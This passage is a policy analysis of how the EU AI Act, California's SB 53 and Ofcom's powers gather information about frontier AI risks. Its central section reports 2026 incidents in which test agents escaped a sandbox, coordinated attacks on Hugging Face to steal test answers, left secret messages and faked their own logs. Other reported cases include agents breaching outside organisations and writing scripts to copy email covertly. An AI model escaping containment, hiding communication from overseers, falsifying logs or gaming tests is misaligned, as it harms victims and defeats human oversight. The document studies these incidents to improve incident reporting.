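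Developers may not have to tell the Commission about some models they use only internally. The Act covers models that a company places on the EU market. The Commission counts internal use as placing on the market at least when the model is essential to a product or service for others in the EU, or when it affects the rights of people there. A model that only helps researchers with experiments may fall outside the Act. The position is less clear for a model that writes much of the code for a company's next product, and the company could argue that the Act does not cover it. The American laws require summaries of any assessments of internal use, so California may receive information about these models that the Commission does not.

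Article 52 also requires the Commission to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published and to keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential business information. It is unclear whether the Commission has published the list. The Act sets no deadline for first publishing it and doesn't specify what each entry must contain. Even a complete list would be only a registry of models, which could help a government fill in the "models concerned" field of a risk register.

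### Technical documentation stays with the company until officials ask

*Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation, including the training and testing process and the evaluation results, and to keep it up to date. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises as the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. For systemic-risk models, the annex adds the evaluation strategy and results, and a description of any adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave or to defeat its safeguards. Providers of some open-source models are exempt from writing the documentation, unless the model is a systemic-risk model.

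These files could supply much of what a register needs on capabilities and safeguards, but the company has to provide them only "upon request". The AI Office must make that request, and national authorities that want the information must go through it. A notification helps because officials then know that a file on the model should exist. The Commission has also opened a whistleblower tool, which employees could use to alert officials to problems they would not otherwise have known to ask about. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026.

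Developers share some information without being asked, but it serves other purposes. They give businesses that build products on their models a separate set of documents on each model's capabilities and limitations. They also publish a summary of the content used for training, which helps copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work.

Officials may find it difficult to compare one company's file with another's. Article 53 lets the Commission set measurement methods so that documentation is comparable and verifiable, but it singles out computing resources and energy use, so officials may find it easier to compare models' electricity consumption than dangerous capabilities such as helping someone make a pathogen.

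### A duty to assess risks, but not to send in the assessment

Providers of systemic-risk models have four further duties under *Article 55*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act. (The institute is a non-profit organisation that works on risks from advanced technology.) They must:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing;
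- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use;
- track, document and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Under Article 55, a company that never evaluated a systemic-risk model would break the law whatever its own policy promised, unlike in California. But the article doesn't list the hazards a company must test for, specify how much effort is enough, or name the "standardised protocols" it requires.

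Only one of the four duties, incident reporting, requires a company to send the Commission anything. Companies record test results in the technical documentation, which officials may or may not request. The Act therefore requires companies to produce evidence about hazards but does not ensure that the Commission reads it.

A company must report relevant information about a serious incident, and possible corrective measures, "without undue delay". The Act defines serious incidents for AI systems (the finished products), and the Commission applies the same definition to models. An incident is serious if the model directly or indirectly caused death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

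The Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's parameters and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's control. A developer would therefore have to report stolen parameters even if the theft had not yet harmed anyone, which SB 53 does not require. This is the Commission's interpretation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

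California's SB 53 can require a developer to report that a model deceived it to get round monitoring, even if staff stopped the model before it did any damage. Under the Commission's definition, the company could argue that this was not a serious incident because there was no harm or security breach. A European register could therefore omit some of the most informative near misses.

The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*). It also made clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may reassure companies that are unsure whether to report an incident, though the law firm notes that nobody yet knows whether the principle will hold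 in practice.

### What signatories of the Code of Practice add

Independent experts wrote the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, to give companies a way to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. The Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. Its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of systemic-risk models. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

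Signatories write a safety and security framework, much as large developers do in California, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework sets out risk tiers for each hazard, which the company defines mainly by what a model can do. One tier for cyberattacks might begin when a model can find serious flaws in ordinary software, and the next when it can carry out an entire attack on a well-defended network.

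The company must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions. None of the American laws expressly requires such a forecast. Officials who keep a register could use the forecasts to schedule reviews and to warn ministries before a capability arrives. But each company defines its own tiers, so officials couldn't simply average the forecasts. If one company expects to pass its third tier in March and another in December, the company with the December forecast might still be the first to build a model that can help a novice make a weapon.

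The Code's most useful document for a register is the Model Report. A signatory sends one to the AI Office for each systemic-risk model by the time it places the model on the market, with a short grace period in some cases, and updates it afterwards. The report describes the model and its behaviour, and explains why the company considers the risks acceptable. It includes the company's risk analysis, test results and safeguards, and any reports from outside evaluators. It also contains random samples of the model's inputs and outputs during tests, so that officials can judge whether the company interpreted the results fairly.

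A Model Report could therefore provide a first draft of the register fields for the hazard and its pathway, the capability level, the safeguards and the evidence. But it is the developer's own account, and it may not arrive until the model's release, which is too late to help others prepare. The public may see much less, since signatories to the Code commit to publishing summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

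For incidents, the Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines for the first report. The time runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of the model's parameters;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

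Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, and it must send a final report within 60 days of the resolution. The reports should identify the model, reconstruct the chain of events and analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A register compiler would learn far more from the final report than from the short description California requires, because a root-cause analysis could show whether the same failure might happen with another company's model.

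### What companies that don't sign must show

The Code is voluntary, but the Act also applies to companies that don't sign it. A company that follows neither the Code nor an official European standard must show the European Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* asks such companies to submit a report on how they intend to comply. The Commission's fuller guidelines suggest a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the Code, and say non-signatories should expect more requests for information.

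The Commission also expects "proactive reporting" from every provider of a systemic-risk model, whether or not it has signed, but this isn't a statutory duty. A non-signatory might persuade the Commission that its methods are adequate without ever sending anything like a Model Report for each new model. It would have to notify the Commission of its models and report serious incidents, but officials would probably have to ask for the rest. The register could then contain detailed entries on cooperative companies' models and thin ones on everyone else's, which might make the cooperative companies look more dangerous.

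| Information | When the Commission gets it | What it could add to a register |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Unasked, within two weeks | That the model exists, who is developing it and roughly how much compute it takes |
| Arguments against classification | Unasked, if the company contests | Some evidence on capabilities, chosen by the company |
| Technical documentation | On request | Design, training, tests and their results |
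| Serious incident report | Unasked, without undue delay; fixed deadlines for signatories | Harm that has occurred, its causes and any safeguards that failed |
| Safety and security framework | Unasked, from signatories | Methods, risk tiers and forecasts |
| Model Report | Unasked, from signatories | Hazards, capabilities, safeguards and test results for one model |
| Report on alternative compliance | Submitted by non-signatories | How the company intends to manage risk |

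Without the Code, incident reports would be the main evidence about hazards that the Commission received without asking, and a register that relied on them would record most dangers only after something had gone wrong. Notifications come much earlier but mainly establish that a model exists. Under the Code, developers provide much of the information about hazards that would otherwise be missing between notification and an incident, as long as the companies with the most capable models continue to follow it.

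### The 2026 Omnibus left these duties alone

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act to delay and simplify parts of it. The amending law, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, came into force on 27 July. It postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but didn't amend Articles 51 to 55 or Article 78, so frontier developers' duties towards the Commission are unchanged.

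Changes elsewhere in the Act may still affect what the Commission learns. The AI Office now supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. If such a system is high-risk, the provider will report serious incidents to the AI Office rather than to a national authority. These reports could show how frontier models fail in ordinary use, although the first of the postponed rules won't apply until December 2027. Subject to the normal budget process, the Omnibus also requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, which it will need to read the Model Reports.

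### Who else may see the information

Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, source code, and public and national security interests in the information it receives. Two other rules in the article, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, could make a register harder to maintain. Officials may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess risk and exercise their powers under the Act, so a company might object to a request made purely to fill gaps in a register. They must also delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for, so an official checking a two-year-old entry might find that the Commission had deleted the original test results.

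A government outside the EU has no right to these documents. Article 78 allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with the "regulatory authorities" of countries that have concluded confidentiality arrangements guaranteeing adequate protection. The exchange must also be necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. To receive a Model Report from Brussels, Britain would need a confidentiality arrangement and probably a body that counts as a regulatory authority. AISI might not qualify, because it tests models but has no regulatory powers over their developers.

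## Did the reporting duties bring the 2026 incidents to governments' notice?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. California's reporting duties had applied since January 2026, and the European Union's since August 2025. OpenAI notified the EU authorities. California's officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to notify them.

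### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks and put the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet. The agents escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or attack another company. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

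The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. About 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could leave notes for one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced on 16 July that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent. OpenAI found evidence of the escape on 18 or 19 July, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien. On 21 July, OpenAI told the public that the agents were its own.

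The victim, Hugging Face, noticed the attack before OpenAI did. California sued OpenAI in November, and the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* records OpenAI's claim that it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July. Both could be true if the news from Hugging Face prompted OpenAI to look. Either way, OpenAI discovered the attack about a week after it started, and California's reporting deadline runs only from discovery. If the agents had chosen a target with weaker monitoring, perhaps nobody would have noticed.

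The reported start date has also changed. Covino and colleagues date the agents' first escape attempt to about 9 July. OpenAI's report described agents gaining unauthorised internet access between June and July, and the company has acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May, according to Mission Local. If OpenAI had filed a report with California in early August, it might have given a start date that it later learned was wrong. SB 53 would have allowed the company to correct the date but not required it to.

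### Why California's definition did not cover the attack

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the attack with the four categories of critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Three clearly did not apply, because they require actual harm. OpenAI lost control of hundreds of agents, but they injured nobody, and the damage was far below the scale of a catastrophe.

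The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, but it need not cause harm.

When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, they could not tell whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents had got round their restrictions and then tried to pass a test with stolen answers, which looks deceptive, but they might simply have been using every available means to complete the task. The public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs. The faked logs are much stronger evidence of deception than the stolen answers, because developers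 use logs to monitor their agents.

KQED reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and the wording supports them, because it covers evaluations designed to elicit deception and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking ability. The exclusion would apply more clearly if a model had tricked its monitors after a researcher challenged it to.

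The last condition is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's capabilities increase the harm it could do, and that an attack with limited financial damage and no injuries falls far short of a catastrophe. OpenAI could reasonably have relied on that argument, but it is also reasonable to think the risk of catastrophe has increased when hundreds of agents can coordinate an attack for two and a half days without their developer noticing. The law sets no baseline for measuring an increase, so a company can choose one that suits it.

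On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified at a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR had not yet published its findings about the faked logs, so his conclusion may have been easier to defend then than at the end of the month. Cal OES does not appear to have changed its position. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

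That limit is sensible, since a criminal break-in at OpenAI's payroll system would reveal very little about frontier AI. But here the developer's own models carried out the attack, and officials would need to know that to assess loss of control. According to Cal OES's page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, mandatory reporting is needed to give the government and the public "timely and accurate information". In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI supplied the information without being required to.

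California probably lost little in this case. OpenAI told the public within three days of finding the evidence, while SB 53 would have allowed 15 days and required only a short description. The gap matters more when a company chooses not to disclose an incident.

### What OpenAI told Brussels

OpenAI notified the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. It is less certain that the AI Act required OpenAI to do so.

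The Commission counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting them. An attack on Hugging Face's systems seems to qualify. But the Commission's examples, such as stolen parameters, concern the security of the developer's own model, and OpenAI could have argued that an attack on another company does not count. It could also have argued that the unreleased model was outside the Act because it was not yet on the EU market.

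A cautious company would probably have reported the attack anyway. The Commission was due to gain the power to fine companies on 2 August, two weeks after OpenAI's discovery, and nobody could be sure how it would interpret the rules. The European definition is broad enough that not reporting is risky, whereas a company that doesn't report in California has a good legal defence because the definition there is narrow. That difference may explain much of what each government received.

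OpenAI also informed American law enforcement and other government authorities, a spokesperson told Bloomberg. Covino and colleagues note that no federal law required reports on internal models or incidents, so what those officials learned depended on what the company chose to tell them.

### How the other incidents came to light

OpenAI's announcement prompted other companies to examine their own tests, and they quickly found similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). That week, KQED named Meta, Google DeepMind, Mistral and xAI among the developers that had not disclosed any containment failure, and warned that they might still have had some. Within days, Meta and Anthropic each disclosed one, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

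Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured evaluations, with some breaches dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). If Anthropic did not yet know about the breaches in April, a duty to report within 15 days of discovery could not have produced a report then. For incidents like these, a duty to search the records of past tests might help more than a shorter deadline.

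California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint also lists unauthorised access to foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information among the attacks that OpenAI and others identified only after the one on Hugging Face. This is probably the same incident. If so, the June access came before the Hugging Face attack but went undetected until at least mid-July, too late to serve as an early warning.

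Reuters revealed another case in September, when it linked OpenAI to autonomous agents that had hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover this incident or the breaches at Anthropic and Meta.

Anthropic itself reported the mildest case to the government. It had asked a model to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised.

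In the table, a dash marks a point that these accounts do not settle.

| Incident | Who discovered it | Who told the public | When a government learned of it | Did a law require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it to its own agents about a week after it began | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | American authorities by late July; EU authorities by mid-September at the latest | Not in California, according to Cal OES; arguable in the EU |
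| OpenAI's models access Australian government data, June | OpenAI or a third party, after the Hugging Face attack | — | — | Probably not in California, as nobody has reported injuries or a catastrophe |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations, from April | Anthropic | Anthropic, on 30 July | By 30 July, when Anthropic published it | Not in California |
| Meta's system breaches an outside organisation | Meta | Meta, days after OpenAI's announcement | When Meta published it, if not before | Not in California |
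| OpenAI's agents hijack a German website, May | — | Reuters, in September | — | Not in California |
| Anthropic's model files visa applications, May and August | Anthropic | Anthropic, in October | By October, from Anthropic | Apparently not |
| OpenAI's agent writes scripts to copy outgoing email secretly, autumn | OpenAI | OpenAI, on 18 November | By 18 November, when OpenAI published it | Arguable in California, because the agent may have intended to deceive |

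No government is known to have first learned of any of these incidents through a mandatory report to an American state. Reports to California are confidential, so the state may have received some that are not publicly known. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The first annual summary from Cal OES, due on 1 January 2027, may partly resolve this.

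The email scripts were a near miss, because the agent never ran them. OpenAI was unsure why the agent had written them but suspected a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions. If so, other companies that train their models the same way might see the same behaviour, so the incident would be worth recording in a register even though it harmed nobody.

The table leaves out many incidents. OpenAI admitted to the California Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The count is OpenAI's own and may include trivial incidents, and IBTimes UK notes that these are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*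 reports OpenAI's response that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims. Even so, California learned the figure through its Attorney General's investigation, and a register based only on critical safety incident reports might have recorded none of these incidents.

### Proposals for a wider trigger

Under the state laws, a company must report an incident if it involved deception and demonstrated increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena's biggest objection is that often nobody can know either of those things without the investigation that a report is meant to start. The faked logs, for example, were among the best evidence that the attack met the deception condition, and the public learned of them more than a month after OpenAI had discovered the attack.

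Developers would instead report the events most likely to change what a government or the public understands about risk. An event might qualify because it was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or involved a failed safeguard. Deception or loss of control would still be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. Model theft would count even if nobody had yet been harmed. A regulator could adjust the list within limits, because an event that is surprising this year may be well understood the next.

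The attack on Hugging Face would have qualified on all three grounds, and OpenAI would have known that within a day or two. However, "unexpected" is a vague legal term, so a company could claim to have expected almost anything. The other two grounds would be easier to enforce because they concern what the model did and which protection failed.

Arnold and Llerena also want reports to include how difficult the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen anything similar before. These details would affect how officials update a register. If the sandbox was weak, officials should lower their confidence in OpenAI's safeguards but needn't raise their estimate of the models' abilities very much. If it was strong, they should probably raise their estimate of the models' abilities but needn't lower their confidence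 in the safeguards very much. They couldn't tell which was the case from a short statement that some agents escaped and attacked a company.

GovAI's brief goes further on what should happen after a report. It makes seven recommendations:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases.
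4. Make it easier to trace an agent to the company running it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test "safe harbour" arrangements, which would give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly.
7. Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

The fourth, a reliable way to identify agents, would have helped in July, when five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's. It might let a victim contact the right developer at once, and would give officials a source of reports that does not depend on the developer noticing anything. The fifth would help prevent an investigation from failing because a company had routinely deleted its logs.

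On 21 August, OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor those models for serious incidents. According to The Next Web, OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and expose that party's confidential information.

This wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face and probably the access to Australian government data. The word "could" might also bring in near misses. But OpenAI's wording would leave out some incidents that a register should contain. California alleges that swarms of agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. The wording would not cover this because no third party was involved. Yet an agent that can take over its developer's systems is at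 least as worrying as one that can break into another company's. The wording would also miss a model that sabotaged a power station without reading any confidential information.

Matias and Zhang identify a gap that none of these changes to developers' duties would close. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models that anyone can download could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If a stranger ran such a worm, the model's developer might never find out, so officials would also need reports from victims, security companies and the public.

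### The case for a narrow trigger

Legislators had reasons for setting a high threshold. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes the reporting system as a way to track "severe or high-risk events". The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), an industry body's brief, similarly emphasises getting actionable information to the right people in time. A report about a minor failure that the developer has already fixed may give an emergency office nothing to act on.

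Too many reports could also hide the important ones. METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web application took a screenshot of a fake version instead. If developers had to report every attempt to break a rule, officials might receive thousands of such reports and overlook the one about a break-in. A trigger limited to actual loss of control would produce far fewer. If five companies each had 80 cases, a small team could read the 400 short reports but could not investigate them all.

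Cost is a further objection. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, argued that OpenAI's proposal would push costs onto smaller developers and create a "moat" around established ones (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He also accepted that the protections may be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI itself had warned Governor Gavin Newsom that early-stage teams often cannot absorb compliance costs.

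Most of this burden comes from monitoring. OpenAI says its new safeguards for training and evaluation required substantial engineering work and delayed its research. A short description of an incident, by contrast, should take a few hours. Legislators could widen the duty to report without adopting everything OpenAI asked for, but companies that do very little monitoring would then find few incidents to report.

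The companies that look hardest for incidents will report the most. If regulators and journalists treat a high count as proof of carelessness, developers have a reason to look less. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, and setting minimum requirements for risk assessments so that companies cannot avoid reporting by not looking. Anonymous reports would make a register less useful, since an entry should record which models have failed. Officials would still have that information if companies reported confidentially under their own names and the published figures were anonymised.

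Brief notices and longer reports could have different triggers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines an incident as an event that caused real-world harm or could have done so, and this broad definition would suit a brief notice. Arnold and Llerena would require more demanding disclosures only for the narrower categories in today's laws. They also suggest that a company still dealing with an incident could send a simple notice first and the details later. With those limits, the objections about cost and volume are much weaker, and they do not justify a threshold that excluded the attack on Hugging Face.

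### What had changed by the end of November

The definition in SB 53 had not. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that on 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable.

The recommendations, which came out on 18 November, would expand incident reporting, require independent testing and let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days. The shorter deadline would make little difference unless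 legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, because the deadline applies only to incidents that companies must report. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

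The federal government also acted after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force created in October, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. It is unclear what penalty, if any, a company would face for ignoring the task force's demand. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) observed on 30 November that companies still decide how, when and what to report after an AI system breaks out.

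New York's and Illinois's incident-reporting duties begin on 1 January 2027 and use the same four categories. Unless those states change the categories, a developer whose agents repeat the Hugging Face attack that month could argue that it owes neither state a report.

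## Can a regulator obtain the rest by demanding information?

A developer with no duty to report something may still have to disclose it if a regulator sends an information notice, a binding demand that a named company supply specified information by a set date. A disclosure duty lets the company make the first judgement about what it has to report, but with a notice the regulator decides what is relevant, and the company has to answer even if it considers the matter trivial.

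Ofcom has used notices since 2025 to collect internet companies' own risk assessments. It also keeps a statutory register, so its experience is a good test of whether notices can fill one. The European Commission has been able to send similar demands to AI developers since August 2026.

### What Ofcom can demand

Section 100 of the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom demand any information it needs for its online safety work, or to decide whether to act. That work includes the risk assessment behind its register, so Ofcom can demand information for the register without suspecting a company of breaking the law.

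Ofcom can require a company to obtain or generate information as well as hand over existing files. It can also require the company to let officials watch remotely while it demonstrates its systems or runs a test on them. People outside the company can receive notices too if they appear to hold relevant information. Ofcom's demands must be proportionate to how it intends to use the answers.

Each notice must describe the information, explain why Ofcom needs it, set a deadline and warn of the consequences of not answering. Ofcom chooses the deadline under the Act. A company that ignores a notice risks the same maximum fine as one that neglects its risk assessment. Knowingly or recklessly giving false information is a crime. Ofcom can also require a company to name a senior manager responsible for the answer, and prosecutors can charge that manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent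 an offence.

Actual fines have been far below the maximum. Ofcom's *Online Safety industry bulletin* (2026) reports a £600,000 fine for Youngtek Solutions, which had failed to keep children away from pornography and to answer a formal request. A fine of that size would hardly affect a leading AI company, so a regulator of frontier AI would need to be willing to impose much larger ones.

Section 104 of the Act lets Ofcom obtain a "skilled person's report", in which an outside expert examines a suspected failure to comply or a risk of one. Ofcom can appoint the expert or make the company appoint one whom Ofcom approves. The company pays the expert, and its staff must help. A similar power over AI developers would let a regulator with few technical staff send a specialist in containment to examine a company's sandboxes. But the regulator would first need grounds to think the company had broken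 a rule or might break one, so the power would not suit a general survey of hazards.

Ofcom can't use these powers to investigate frontier AI as a whole. The Act covers some generative AI services, and Ofcom could ask the operator of one about illegal content. But it would struggle to justify why its online safety work required the results of hacking tests on an unreleased model. A British frontier AI register would therefore need new legislation, though Parliament could reuse much of the Act's wording.

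### What companies sent to Ofcom

Ofcom began its first collection in March 2025, when companies' first assessments were due. Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to monitor compliance with the illegal content risk assessment duties* (2025) lists its aims as monitoring compliance, seeing how companies applied the guidance and encouraging good practice. It does not list gathering evidence for the register as an aim.

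In response to its notices, Ofcom received 104 records that year, 72 on illegal content and 32 on harm to children, totalling more than 10,000 pages. Ofcom's *Online Safety Risk Assessments* (2025) found "notable issues" in how companies had assessed risks and kept records. Nicole Nolan, who works on risk management at Ofcom, described the problems at an event summarised in *What Ofcom’s Year 1 Reviews Reveal About Year 2 OSA Risk Assessments*, an article by Resolver, which sells risk-management services.

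Several companies treated the absence of detected harm as evidence that the risk was low. Nolan said Ofcom expects a higher risk rating where a company can't see what is happening, as on an encrypted service. Other companies listed safety measures without showing that they worked, or grouped similar harms together, so Ofcom couldn't tell whether they had assessed each one. Only 29% of the illegal content records named a person responsible for the assessment.

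Ofcom had serious concerns about 11 providers' assessments, and it asked five to reconsider their risk levels. Resolver reports that all sent revised versions or further information. Snap, which runs Snapchat, made the best-documented change. Ofcom offered it "compliance remediation", a short final chance to fix its illegal content assessment instead of facing a formal investigation. Snap submitted a new version on 1 December 2025, and Ofcom took no further action. According to Ofcom's *Pressing platforms to prioritise safety by design* (2026), the revised assessment will make Snap adopt a broad range of safety measures.

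So a regulator that collects a document by notice can also reject it and get a better one. Ofcom could do this partly because companies had to meet a legal standard by producing a "suitable and sufficient" assessment. Cal OES has no similar standard to apply to a quarterly summary that contains very little information.

The second round began on 1 April 2026, when Ofcom sent notices to 30 providers covering 43 services. It asked for more than 70 assessments by 31 July. Ofcom said it would use them to identify gaps in risk assessments and drive improvements. It doesn't appear to have published its findings yet.

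### The companies' assessments did not shape the register update

Ofcom updated its register in June 2026, after the government had made cyberflashing (sending unwanted images of genitals) and encouraging serious self-harm priority offences under the Act. By then Ofcom had held the first-year assessments for months, including the companies' own ratings of suicide risk, but it appears not to have used them as evidence.

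Ofcom's *Illegal Harms updates* (2026) explains where the new material came from. Ofcom proposed adding a small amount of evidence published since December 2024, consulted on the draft and received 16 responses. It then added any evidence respondents supplied that passed a quality check covering method, ethics, reliability, independence and narrative. Ofcom names universities, civil society organisations and law enforcement among its likely sources for future updates, but doesn't mention the risk assessments.

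Ofcom doesn't explain the omission, but a company's rating of its own service would probably not pass a test of independence easily. The update was also narrow, and the assessments may have influenced staff in ways the statement does not record. Still, Ofcom had a legal right to this information, received thousands of pages of it, and updated the register mainly from research and submissions it could have obtained without a notice.

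The ratings suggest why that was sensible. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Systematic failures in Online Safety Act risk assessments* (2025), a briefing by a suicide-prevention charity, points out that only one of 69 illegal content assessments rated its service high-risk for suicide offences. No platform rated itself high-risk for exposing children to content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders, and one major platform claimed to be low-risk for every harm it analysed. The charity cites research in which more than a third of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had seen such content on six of the largest sites in the previous week.

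That research is better evidence against the children's ratings than against the illegal content ratings, because most self-harm content is legal. Even so, a register that averaged the companies' answers would have recorded suicide as a minor problem on British social media.

The charity also accuses Ofcom of tacitly endorsing most of the ratings, because it asked only five providers to reconsider them and relied on private discussions instead of quick, visible enforcement. Ofcom says that discussions can work, as they did with Snap, and that it will take enforcement action against companies that don't improve. In its report on the first year, it acknowledged "outstanding concerns" about several providers' assessments. Ofcom may not agree with every rating it left unchallenged, since it may have lacked the time or evidence to dispute some of them. But outsiders can't tell which ratings Ofcom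 believes, and a government that built a register from company assessments would have to decide which to accept.

The same charity gave an example of knowledge reaching the register by another route. In its response to the draft, the Molly Rose Foundation (2026) says it had been warning Ofcom since February 2024 about "Com networks", groups whose members compete to cause harm and coerce children into hurting themselves. Ofcom added evidence about their use of direct and group messages in the 2026 update. It declined to write specific safety measures for them, saying that existing measures already address many of the risks and that it was pressing the services where the groups are most active.

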